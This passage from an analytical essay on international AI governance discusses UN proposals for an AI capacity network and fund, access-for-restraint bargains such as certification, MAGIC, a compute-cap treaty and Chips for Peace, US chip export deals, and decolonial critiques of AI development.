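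The advisory body concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to inspect states and enforce rules, though it left the possibility open in case the risks grew. Access and benefits rose from two of the seven functions to three of the seven recommendations, probably in part because states can support a training network without letting anyone inspect their laboratories.

### The evidence of unequal access

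The advisory body's final report uses supercomputers to measure unequal access to compute. It reports that developing countries hosted none of the world's 100 most powerful clusters, and that only one African country appeared in the top 300. The measure is rough because most of these machines, as the body admits, lack the graphics processors that advanced AI needs. The count also evidently leaves out China, which had machines high on the list and calls itself a developing country.

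In July 2026, Guterres said that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent, according to *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*. That leaves 10 per cent for all other countries.

Most developers rent computing power from cloud companies instead of owning supercomputers, so the price can matter more than the location. The advisory body knew of one company in the global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, that had spent $70 million training a large language model for three months. The body said owning the processors would have cost many times less than renting them, so a developer who cannot afford to buy them may end up paying far more.

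About half of the leading health data sets come from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America, one in Europe and one in Asia. A diagnostic system trained on such data may work less well for patients in Africa. People without birth records or bank accounts may leave no data at all, and the advisory body warned that they could find it harder to get credit or government benefits.

In August 2024 the advisory body also surveyed more than 120 experts from 38 countries. Forty-six per cent thought AI would probably have a major positive impact on progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals within three years in richer countries, but 21 per cent thought so for poorer ones. About 70 respondents then rated the barriers facing poorer countries from 1 to 5. Weak technological and communications infrastructure scored 4.46, lack of compute 4.44, and difficulty in training people to develop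 new models 4.38. Lack of access to existing models scored lower, at 3.93.

These answers suggest that free chatbot subscriptions would not remove the larger obstacles. They cannot show that inputs matter more than money, because respondents could not choose a shortage of money from the 13 barriers listed.

### The capacity development network

The network would link training and research centres, ideally with at least one or two in every region. The centres would teach officials how to govern AI, and provide trainers, data and computing time to researchers and entrepreneurs working on local problems. A university team in Senegal, for instance, might adapt a model overnight on an otherwise idle machine in Brazil. The network would also offer online courses, fellowships at universities and technology companies, and "sandboxes", which are controlled settings for testing a system before release.

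The advisory body compared this plan to a "distributed-CERN", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of states runs jointly. Whereas CERN brings scientists to one enormous machine, the network would strengthen centres in many countries to keep equipment and talent from collecting in one place.

Centres would contribute what they already had, and the global fund would give them additional money. The UN's AI office would handle strategy and partnerships, help new centres join, and arrange for centres to share compute. This would keep the UN's own costs low, but a centre with few computers would depend on the others to share theirs.

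### The global fund for AI

The advisory body wanted a fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country would have a minimum of AI capacity. The body did not promise access to the most advanced computing power, which even rich countries and companies struggle to obtain.

The fund would pay for shared computers on which developers could adapt free models with local data or train small and medium-sized models, such as one that teaches farmers in their own language. It would also pay for high-quality data sets that no company has a commercial reason to build, and for research on AI for development.

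Governments, companies and philanthropists would contribute, and users of the computers might pay modest fees. An independent board, advised by scientists, would decide how to spend the money. Its members would come from governments, business, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies.

Contributors could give computing time, models, training or data instead of cash, but the board would need to watch these gifts closely. A cloud company that donates computing time may gain a future customer, because a developer who has built a product on its system will find it expensive to switch. The advisory body therefore asked for independent oversight of donations in kind as well as cash.

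### The global AI data framework

The data framework would consist mainly of agreed principles and model contracts. The advisory body suggested that an agency such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model laws for cross-border business, start the process. Countries at different levels of development would then negotiate, with help from international organisations. They would set common standards for showing where training data came from and support new ways to exchange data.

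One of these is a data trust, in which trustees control access to data on behalf of the people who supplied it. A cooperative of Kenyan dairy farmers, for example, could place its records in a trust. The trustees might let one company pay to train a model on the records and refuse another whose purpose the farmers disliked.

The framework would have no budget, though the fund and the network could help write the contracts and store the data. Of the three proposals, only this one would let people in poorer countries sell something rather than just receive help. But it would create no new rights over data, and its results need not be legally binding, so a company that had already collected the farmers' records from a public website would have little reason to start paying for them.

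### What governments adopted

The UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, neither of them legally binding. The United States led the March resolution, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. China led the July resolution, on international cooperation in building AI capacity. It passed without a vote and had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. The July resolution called on countries to help developing nations catch up. It also called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which suits China because American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips. The two rivals could both support capacity building partly because the resolution did not require either to spend anything.

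In September 2024, a few days after the final report came out, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology within a wider UN pact. They agreed to create the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, but not the fund. In the passage quoted on the United Nations page *Objective 5.9*, they only asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options". The page lists this milestone as completed because Guterres submitted his report. Governments also asked a UN commission to form a working group on data, which could discuss principles but not set up trusts or markets.

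The UN Secretary-General sorted countries into five tiers of AI capacity in that report. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and connections, scarce data, few experts and usually no national AI strategy. Tier 1 countries have basic computers in universities or ministries and are running pilot projects. Tier 4 countries train their own large models. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

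Guterres proposed a fund, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, to help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. Each country would acquire a "minimum irreducible" capacity, meaning enough skills, compute, data and models to begin experimenting, along with a national strategy and links to other countries. A steering committee that included donors, UN agencies and representatives of the recipients would make the decisions, and independent experts would assess each investment.

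If the fund divided its money equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing states, each would receive between $11 million and $33 million. Even $33 million is less than half of what the company in the advisory body's example spent on one training run. It could pay for a modest shared computer, some courses and a few data sets, which is roughly what Guterres had in mind.

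At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres asked for the full $3 billion. He said this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion. Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026) gives the target but no donors or amounts pledged.

The network has made more progress, opening in Geneva on 5 July 2026 after almost two years of preparation, with members from 19 countries and organisations. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026) lists institutions from Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Vietnam and the African Union among the signatories. Germany is the only G7 country on that list. The members plan to write a shared curriculum, widen access to open computing and data, and exchange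 researchers.

### China's part

A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai helped lead preparations for the network, together with institutions from Senegal, India and other countries. The university says the centre took the lead in planning the network's temporary secretariat and drafting its rules. The university has reason to emphasise its own role, but if its account is accurate, Chinese researchers had considerable influence on how the network will work. The centre also trains officials, researchers and business people from developing countries, including countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas investment.

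Shen Jian, a Chinese diplomat at the UN in Geneva, attended the launch. He said that China supported global AI governance "within the UN framework" and wanted the network to help developing countries cooperate, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026).

But China is also building its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that it began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, a year after China proposed it. A developing country can join both this organisation and the UN network, and may get more from each if they compete for its support. The competition also gives other powers a reason to contribute to the UN's efforts, because if they stay away, China will have more say in the training and standards that poorer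 countries adopt.

### Cost

The advisory body learned from its consultations that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation, so it kept its proposals small. The AI office would draw on existing UN staff, the network would connect existing centres, and the fund would be "relatively modest". Guterres later added that the fund could close once it had met its goals. He also argued that cutting spending on AI now would be short-sighted, because countries that gain basic capacity will become new markets for the companies and states that helped them.

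The low price limits what the plan can do. The fund would also close after a few years, but Guterres says elsewhere in the same report that AI skills need constant updating and therefore continuing investment. Computers wear out too. A country that reached tier 1 with a grant might slip back unless its own budget or a lender took over the costs.

### Duplication

When the interim report appeared, Tech Policy Press asked in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* whether the UN should develop new institutions or rely on existing UN bodies to adapt rules that already bind states and companies. Many organisations were soon offering money and training as well. In early 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent. In October 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were preparing to start work in five countries under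 their AI 10 Billion Initiative (Whitehead 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*).

Guterres replies that many announcements do not identify where the money will come from, and that most cover a single country or region. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, recent funding announcements might still leave out 48 vulnerable states elsewhere. A global fund could begin with those states. He also proposes a platform where donors would compare their plans every three months, agree on how to measure results and look for projects to finance together.

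The gap in coverage is a good reason to have a global fund. The platform is a weaker solution because donors would still make their own decisions. It could show that two donors were funding the same project, but it could not stop either of them.

The UN has trouble avoiding duplication even among its own agencies. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, announced an AI for Good Lab at its Geneva summit in July 2026, the same month the capacity network opened. According to AI for Good (2026), the lab will offer developing countries advice on policy, training, open data and computing power, which is close to what the network does. The lab builds on pilot projects in ten countries, so it may well have practical experience that the network lacks, but a ministry with a handful of AI specialists will now have to deal with both.

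### Voluntary funding

Contributions to the fund would be voluntary, and the UN Secretary-General suggested several ways to raise money without a tax. Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, and raising $3 billion would take $30 trillion at the lower rate. Creditors could also cancel some of a poor country's debt if its government spent an equivalent sum on AI capacity.

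Guterres compares the platforms' donations to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. Unlike the donations, that charge is a compulsory tax in France and several other countries. In almost two decades it has raised less than the $3 billion that Guterres wants to start with.

He also suggests AI development bonds, modelled on bonds that pay for vaccines. Investors supply the money at once, and donor governments repay them over 10 to 20 years. The vaccine bonds nearly doubled the early budget of Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Investors bought them because the governments' pledges to repay were legally binding. Governments would choose whether to back AI bonds, but those that did would then have to pay, like a firm that signed the Windfall Clause.

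A better precedent for voluntary giving is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. It releases money as recipients meet agreed targets, and Guterres recommends the same method for AI. Targets for AI are hard to choose, however. A health programme can count the patients it treats, but numbers of computers and trainees measure only part of a country's AI capacity, according to a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI that is summarised in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Expertise, relevant data and effective institutions also matter. A system that works well in English may fail people who speak other languages, so a government could meet a target of 2,000 trainees while AI still could not understand the Yoruba-speaking farmer.

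Voluntary funding also affects who holds power within the fund. Donors would sit on the steering committee alongside recipients' representatives, but only donors could threaten to stop paying. This is one reason some critics ask for participation instead of charity.

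## Access to AI in return for restraint

The UN proposals require very little of the countries they would help. Under an access-for-restraint bargain, by contrast, states receive AI technology in return for agreeing to limit what they build or to let outsiders oversee it.

The case for such a bargain is that countries far behind the leaders need an incentive to restrict dangerous AI. Strict rules cost a country money, because it has to hire inspectors and turn away companies that might have invested there, while much of the benefit goes to other countries. If the leaders offer nothing in return for restraint, its government may sign an agreement and then barely enforce it, or advertise its lax rules to attract business. Its cooperation matters to everyone, because a pathogen designed with AI in one country can spread to the rest, and a criminal can use a model from anywhere with an internet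 connection.

Access to AI replaces much of what such a country would have gained from its own project, so the country gives up less by stopping. Providing access costs the supplier little, because serving one more user is cheap compared with training a model. The supplier can also cut off some kinds of access if the country breaks its promise, which gives the country a continuing reason to keep it. The leaders could instead refuse to sell the country chips, but that would give it more reason to smuggle them or develop its own. They could also pay it in cash, but it might spend the money on the project they wanted to prevent.

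### The Frontier AI Collaborative

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed the Frontier AI Collaborative. One of its two purposes was to bring AI to people whom companies serve badly. A company may build a model that does not work in their language, charge more than they can afford, or, for fear of copying, restrict its use so tightly that nobody can adapt it to local needs. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and aid programmes, then buy access from leading developers or pay them to build suitable systems. Gavi similarly negotiates bulk contracts with vaccine makers.

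The other purpose, which Ho and colleagues call more speculative, was to give countries a legitimate route to powerful AI. Membership could reward them for regulating AI more strictly or limiting its military use. A neutral coalition with advanced AI might also calm a race between great powers, since the loser would have less to fear from the winner. The coalition's experts could use its models to repair security flaws in power grids and to study dangerous capabilities before hostile groups acquired them.

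Two nuclear institutions served as models for holding a dangerous technology in common. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that it isn't diverted to military use, keeps a bank of low-enriched uranium. A country can buy reactor fuel there if its usual supplier fails to deliver, so it has less reason to build an enrichment plant that could also make material for bombs. The United States proposed the other institution, the Atomic Development Authority, in 1946 to control the most dangerous nuclear activities worldwide, but governments never created it.

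The Collaborative might have to exclude states that were likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that had joined a regulatory agreement. Ho and colleagues give no procedure for dealing with a member that breaks the rules. Expulsion, the obvious penalty, would achieve little if the member had already copied the models.

They have doubts about both purposes. Other kinds of aid might help poor countries more, and a model powerful enough to defend against dangerous AI would probably be dangerous itself if someone stole it. They leave open whether any balance between sharing AI and keeping it secure would work.

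The two purposes also favour different countries. A development programme might start with Chad, where most people are offline, while a safety bargain would start with countries that could soon build dangerous systems, such as the rich Gulf states. Chad has almost no AI industry to restrain, so it has little to offer in return for access. Such a bargain rewards countries for the danger they could pose, with little regard to need, though it may be good security policy.

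### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to adopt minimum safety standards and show that it could enforce them. One version of the standards would require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations), for companies that train such models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

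In return, certified countries could trade AI freely with one another. They would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips and models. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, describes this penalty as exclusion from "valuable trade relationships". Any country that met the standards could join, and one that stopped enforcing them would lose its certificate and the trade that went with it.

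Civil aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines. ICAO cannot ground planes, but the US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from American airports if the country falls short of ICAO standards. A government that wants its airline to fly to New York therefore has a strong reason to supervise it to those standards.

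Trager and colleagues also suggest a way to get countries to enforce the punishment. International agreements often fail because each member would rather leave the costs of punishing a cheat to the others. Under their plan, a country could keep its own certificate only if its laws barred trade with uncertified countries. If Brazil lost its certificate, for example, Canada would have to stop the trade or risk losing its own. Brazil would therefore be punished by default, unless members organised to prevent it.

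The same rule makes the system fragile if a very large market leaves. Members would then have to choose between access to that market and keeping their certificates, and a few might leave too. Each departure would make the certificate less valuable to the remaining members. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that losing a few key markets could set off such a cascade of departures.

They cite research which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims, though governments may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey. They also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. ICAO and better aircraft both deserve some of the credit. An import ban would be harder to enforce for AI than for aviation, because a customs officer can identify a foreign plane but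 cannot easily tell which AI model helped to design a chair.

The plan offers countries that do not lead in AI continued trade more than any new benefit, since its main incentive is the threat of losing chips, models and customers that they could otherwise have had. Trager and colleagues also propose that the organisation monitor companies for governments that could not afford their own regulator, and that either it or a separate body share safe AI technology. But they describe the penalties in far more detail than how the technology would be shared.

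The leading countries would also keep more control over inspections. Their own regulators would supervise their companies, because an international inspector might learn how to build the most advanced models and pass on the secrets. A poorer country could save money by having the organisation supervise its companies instead, but those companies would then have to admit foreign inspectors.

### One laboratory for the world

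The proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), published in October 2023, would require much more of its members. They would ban all training runs above a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP, except those run by MAGIC. Cloud companies would enforce the ban, since they already track how much computing power their customers use.

Members would share the results of MAGIC's research. The first results would probably be scientific discoveries from specialised AI, such as a cancer treatment. MAGIC could give these to every member at almost no extra cost, because a discovery does not run out when more people use it. If the researchers later found a way to build safe general-purpose AI, members would share its economic gains as well. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* calls for equitable distribution but gives no formula for it.

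Members would not sell advanced AI chips, chip designs or manufacturing equipment to countries that refused to join or to members that broke the ban. Most members would have no access to the laboratory's most sensitive research. They would receive a drug or a scientific result, but not the model that produced it. Sharing only the results is safer than handing out powerful models, but it leaves members wholly dependent on the laboratory. Because the treaty would ban competitors, a country unhappy with its share would have no other supplier.

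The timing is even less favourable to members. They would have to stop large training runs immediately, but MAGIC would make its general-purpose models more capable only after proving that less capable ones were safe. If it could not prove this, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. A country could therefore comply for 20 years and receive some useful medicines but none of the promised economic transformation. Avoiding a catastrophe might be enough of a benefit if advanced AI is as dangerous as the proposal assumes, but a government that doubts the danger would see a large immediate sacrifice and an uncertain reward.

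The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to it. It also limits the economic gains to member states, so people whose governments refused to join would receive nothing. This falls short of the common good principle, because those people may have had no influence over the decision.

### One sentence in a treaty

In November 2023, Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote MAGIC, published a draft treaty that would put a similar ban into law. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would need safeguards such as independent audits. Countries would also have to report their large concentrations of advanced chips.

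Article VII, on sharing, is a single sentence in which each state promises to work "in good-faith" towards measures that distribute the benefits of safe AI around the world. It does not specify a sum, a deadline, a recipient or an institution. A separate article commits states to negotiating an international agency, but the agency's tasks are enforcement and safety research, not distribution.

The contrast in precision matters because the restrictions would take effect at once. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives an estimate of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. That is 20 times the limit, so members would have had to give up a system that many of their citizens already used, while the proposal left what they would get in return to later negotiation.

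Any state may join the treaty, and the draft does not deny chips to those that stay out. Members would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. They would settle disputes about the treaty by negotiation or other peaceful means. A country that felt cheated of its benefits would therefore have little recourse. It could leave with six months' notice, but only if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Miotti offered the draft as a template, so governments could write a stronger Article VII, but under the current text members would accept restraint in return for only a promise to discuss the benefits.

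### When restraint pays

An example with two invented countries shows how large the payment for restraint must be. Northland makes the best AI chips and models. Southland makes neither, but could try to build an advanced system of its own without following any safety rules. Over ten years, the attempt would cost $12 billion and have a 20 per cent chance of producing a system worth $150 billion. The expected gain is $18 billion (0.2 × 150 − 12).

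Northland offers access worth 30 if Southland gives up its project and accepts inspections. Complying would cost Southland 4, so it would be left with 26. This is more than 18, and Southland should accept. In general, a country gains from the bargain if

A − c > pV − k,

where A is the value of access, c is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the country's own project succeeds, V is what success would be worth and k is the cost of trying. Southland would accept any access worth more than 22.

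Northland also gains. Southland's project would carry a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would cost Northland 400, an expected loss of 20. Providing access costs Northland 8, so it is 12 better off with the bargain.

Now suppose Northland hands over its model's weights for good. Southland could keep them and secretly continue its own project. It would have a system worth 150 if the project succeeded and Northland's model, worth 30, if it failed. Subtracting 12 for the project and 4 for pretending to comply leaves an expected gain of 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 30 − 16 = 38, which is more than the 26 it gets from complying honestly.

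If Northland can withdraw access when it discovers the project, Southland can expect only 0.2 × 150 − 16 = 14 when it is caught. Cheating then pays only if the chance of being caught is below 50 per cent, so the threat of withdrawal is useful but depends on good inspectors.

But Northland might also use this power for reasons unrelated to safety, such as winning a trade dispute. If there is a 40 per cent chance that it will do so after Southland has closed its project but before Southland has gained anything from access, the bargain is worth 0.6 × 30 − 4 = 14 to Southland. Going alone is worth 18, so Southland should refuse, as it should whenever it thinks the chance is higher than about 27 per cent. Northland therefore has to make a believable promise to withdraw access only for a breach, perhaps by letting an independent body decide whether a breach has occurred.

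Free models change the calculation more. If anyone can download a model worth 24 to Southland, the country can use it without promising anything and can fall back on it if its own project fails. Going alone is then worth 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 24 − 12 = 37.2.

| Situation | Southland accepts and complies | Southland goes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Secure access, no good free models | 26 | 18 |
| 40% chance that Northland withdraws access for its own reasons | 14 | 18 |
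| Secure access, free models worth 24 | 26 | 37.2 |

Northland would now have to offer access worth more than 41.2. Even perfect inspections would not stop Southland from cheating, because if it were caught, it would lose Northland's model, switch to the free one and still expect 33.2.

The example leaves out the harm that an accident would do to Southland itself. If the same accident would also do 100 worth of harm to Southland, its expected gain from going alone in the original case falls from 18 to 13, and a smaller payment will persuade it to stop. Good evidence of danger therefore reduces the payment needed to secure restraint. Ho and colleagues note that many countries follow the Financial Action Task Force's standards against money laundering without being full members, because they think the standards serve their own interests.

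A country that can download an excellent model for free but cannot buy enough chips will struggle to offer it to millions of people or to train a better one. Chips are therefore a stronger bargaining tool than access to models, and two proposals from 2024 use them this way.

### Chips for Peace

In July 2024, Cullen O'Keefe, who had led the work on the Windfall Clause, proposed a bargain between states in *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). Members would commit to regulating advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping chips and dangerous models away from countries outside the agreement. The countries that gained most from AI would have to share some of their gains to compensate other members for the cost of the restrictions.

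The United States and its allies could exclude others because, according to O'Keefe, they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the advanced chip supply chain. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of hardware and software. The organisation's experts would inspect members, and members would assess one another.

O'Keefe gives recipients more influence over what they receive than the 2023 plans do. Recipients would help design the agreement from the start and could choose among subsidised models, help with adapting them, reserved computing power, training and cash. The offer has to be attractive because China may provide technology with fewer conditions. In the two-country example, a Chinese offer, much like a free model, would improve what Southland gets if it refuses.

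O'Keefe sees the same problem with permanent gifts as in the example, which is that a country might join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them. Sharing must therefore be useful to recipients but "robust to their defection", and he admits that whether the plan can work may depend on how this sharing is designed. Subsidised access through a supplier's own data centres would meet this requirement. A course in farm management would too, but a course in training large models might not.

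The plan also assumes that private companies build most advanced AI and that governments regulate them in good faith. If governments decide that AI is vital to national security, they may regulate their leading companies less strictly or build systems themselves. The countries that control the chips could then break the safety rules with little fear of losing access. O'Keefe also thinks the agreement would be seriously weakened if China developed its own advanced chips and did not join.

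### An agreement on chips

Belfield's September 2024 plan combines two institutions. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. A Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries that met the agency's standards import large quantities of the most advanced chips. A country that failed to meet the standards would lose the right to import more, but could regain it by correcting the problem.

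Belfield argues that withdrawing access to chips would hurt because they are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a company that stops buying them cannot keep up with the leaders for long. The argument is strong for a country that wants to train the world's best model, but weaker for one that wants to run a good model in its hospitals, because its existing chips would keep working for years after the ban.

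The remote controls that Dennis and colleagues consider promising would let a supplier get around this. In one design, each chip carries a second processor that slows or stops the chip unless it regularly receives a digital certificate from an outside party. This would make cheating less attractive, but it would also give the recipient more reason to fear that the supplier might cut off the AI its hospitals use during an unrelated dispute.

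The agreement would not affect most electronics. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in an earlier paper that the most advanced AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and only about one in 400,000 of all chips. But the plan depends on advanced AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less compelling if better algorithms let developers do the same work with far fewer chips, or if developers could spread training across many small sites.

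He also expects objections to a hierarchy in which some countries decide who may have the technology. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips, might resent losing access because they lacked approved safety rules. China might see the agreement as hostile. Belfield replies that American export controls already deny advanced chips to some countries, and his plan would at least give them a way to earn access. The comparison with the 2024 controls is fair, but China would have to trust an agency that Belfield thinks may well consist of American allies and exclude China.

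### What the United States asked for

Since 2025, the United States has used access to its AI chips to bargain with other countries. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a "diffusion rule" that divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other adversaries remained barred from buying them. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule and negotiate with countries separately.

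Analysts then debated what should replace it. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, favoured keeping some kind of tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland more generously. It also wanted the US government to stop chip smuggling to China and to use chips as leverage with "geopolitical swing states", countries that might side with either the United States or China. In its view, overly strict controls would drive American companies out of foreign markets, while very loose ones would make smuggling easier.

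In the most prominent deal of 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in the Emirates. The Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones and prevent the diversion of American technology. They also promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those they built at home.

CNAS (2025), another American think tank, supported working with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States in computing power. It also recommended helping partners to obtain useful AI applications, to reduce their desire for advanced computing power of their own. This reasoning is similar to that of the two-country example, in which access makes a separate project less attractive. But CNAS wanted to protect the American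 lead, and falling behind the United States in computing power does not necessarily make a country safer.

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department set different conditions for China, agreeing to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese customers case by case. Shipments could not exceed half the quantity sold in the United States, and the seller had to show that American buyers would not go short. A laboratory had to check the chips' computing power before export, but not the safety of any model that customers might train on them. Customers had to show adequate security and promise not to use the chips for military purposes. The government also collected a 25 per cent tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

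### Safety or alignment with a supplier

Some of these conditions improve safety. Guards and good cybersecurity at a data centre make it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model, whoever owns the building. Limits on military use could also reduce harm if the United States could enforce them. Investment in American data centres, a tariff and priority for American buyers have a different purpose. They bring money or chips to the supplier, whether or not AI is dangerous.

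Trager and colleagues' certification plan would make access depend on safety standards, while the American export policies mainly reward countries for keeping their distance from Beijing. Under the certification plan, a country that stopped inspecting its AI companies should lose its certificate even if it were a loyal American ally, and a country that bought Chinese equipment but met every safety standard should keep its certificate. Under the export policies, the ally would probably keep its chips and the country that bought Chinese equipment might lose them, although a supplier could add safety rules to the same contracts.

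The difference affects whether other countries will trust the bargain. A government can predict the consequences of an inspection standard and decide whether to meet it. It cannot easily predict Washington's foreign policy, as Washington showed when it replaced the diffusion rule within four months. In the two-country example, Southland refuses the offer once it puts the chance of losing access for reasons unrelated to its conduct at 27 per cent. A supplier that uses chips to win every kind of concession raises that chance, and must then offer more to secure restraint on AI.

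The United States accepted no equivalent limits on its own AI companies in these deals. The plans of 2023 and 2024 would also have bound the leading countries, at least formally, which would have given other countries a reason to see the rules as protection against a common danger. If only the buyers have to accept limits, they may reasonably conclude that the purpose is to keep them behind.

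## The case for participation instead of charity

Even with fairer terms for chips, a few suppliers would still decide what to offer and to whom. Some critics object that rich countries and companies choose what AI to build and what to give away, while poorer countries wait to receive it. The critics point out that people in poorer countries already supply the AI industry with data, labour and minerals, and they want those people to help decide what the industry does.

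In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) describe these relations as "coloniality", meaning patterns of power that survive the end of colonial rule. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry. *Decolonial AI* compares technology companies to a metropole, the centre of an empire, and their users to its periphery, though it warns that this comparison can reduce people's lives to a crude opposition between North and South. It also criticises the Asilomar principles for not addressing whose values they represented or why benefits and risks spread so unequally. The principles called for shared benefits but did not specify who would decide what counted as a benefit.

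In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) criticizes a population map that Facebook announced in 2016. The company was using satellite images and computer vision to map where people lived across most of Africa, and it justified the project as a way to provide humanitarian aid and connect people to the internet. Birhane objects that Facebook gave itself the authority to produce this knowledge and that Africans had no say in it. She writes that to many Africans the project sounded like the old colonial message that outsiders knew what they needed and that they should be grateful. She does not show that the map hurt anyone, and it may have helped aid workers find remote villages.

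Birhane objects to a business model in which large foreign companies choose the problems, collect the data and keep the profits. She does not reject AI, or even AI developed in the West. She praises a model that a Kenyan researcher and her team built to detect early disease in cassava plants.

### A debt, local knowledge and a right to decide

The critics make three claims that are easy to confuse but support different remedies: that the AI industry owes poorer countries a debt, that recipients know their own needs best, and that people have a right to decide on what affects them.

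The claim about debt starts from what poorer countries supply. Workers there label images and text to train AI systems, often for very low pay and with little legal protection. Miners extract the nickel, cobalt and graphite that go into batteries. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, adds that people's data flows out of poorer countries, while internet providers there pay more to reach the networks that deliver online content.

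Companies have also used some of these countries as testing grounds. The British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, and intended to use them later in Britain and the United States. Mohamed and colleagues report that it chose the two countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's.

A company can reply that it paid its workers and suppliers the going rate. Mohamed and colleagues accept that labelling brings income and flexible work, but argue that colonial history helped to create the poverty and weak labour laws that keep the rate so low. Even if they are right, a company can pay what it owes without giving anyone a vote. If a labeller works 2,000 hours a year at $1 an hour below a fair wage, the company owes $2,000 to her, not to her government. A country that supplied no data, workers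 or minerals would have no such claim unless it could point to older colonial wrongs.

One argument for participation is that outsiders often choose badly because they don't know local conditions. Birhane cites research on breast cancer in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients tend to be younger than in rich countries, see a doctor later and have fewer treatments available. The researchers concluded that mammograms, which work well in rich countries, were not an effective way to reduce deaths in the region, and that self-examination and examination by a clinician would serve women better. A donor who gave hospitals there an excellent AI system for reading mammograms would therefore be automating a less useful test.

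Local knowledge also reveals harms that a technical test would miss. A foreign supplier may see South Africa's Smart ID card as an ordinary convenience, but the card reminds some citizens of the population register that the apartheid government used to segregate them.

The value of local knowledge is a good argument for consulting people, but a donor can consult them and still make every decision alone. Giving cash is another way to use local knowledge, because a hospital that receives money instead of an AI mammogram reader can spend it on training nurses. However, cash does not influence what AI companies decide to develop.

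The claim about rights is the only one that still holds if the outsiders pay fairly and choose well. A company might pay its labellers generously, study a country's clinics for years and then give them exactly the software they need. If the country could not refuse or change the software, its people would still lack control over something that affects their lives. Png quotes the slogan "nothing about us without us", which has its roots in Central European politics and which disability activists later adopted.

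It is hard to say how strongly a decision must affect people before they deserve a vote. A new chatbot may ruin a translation agency in Lima, but few people think the agency should have been able to veto the chatbot, any more than it should be able to veto a rival agency. A right to vote is easier to defend where the stakes are very high and people cannot opt out. The girl in Azerbaijan whom Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe is in that position if superintelligence could kill her. They would compensate her for the risk with a share of the gains, whereas supporters of participation would also ask who had the authority to impose the risk on her.

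### Benefit without control in the Windfall Clause

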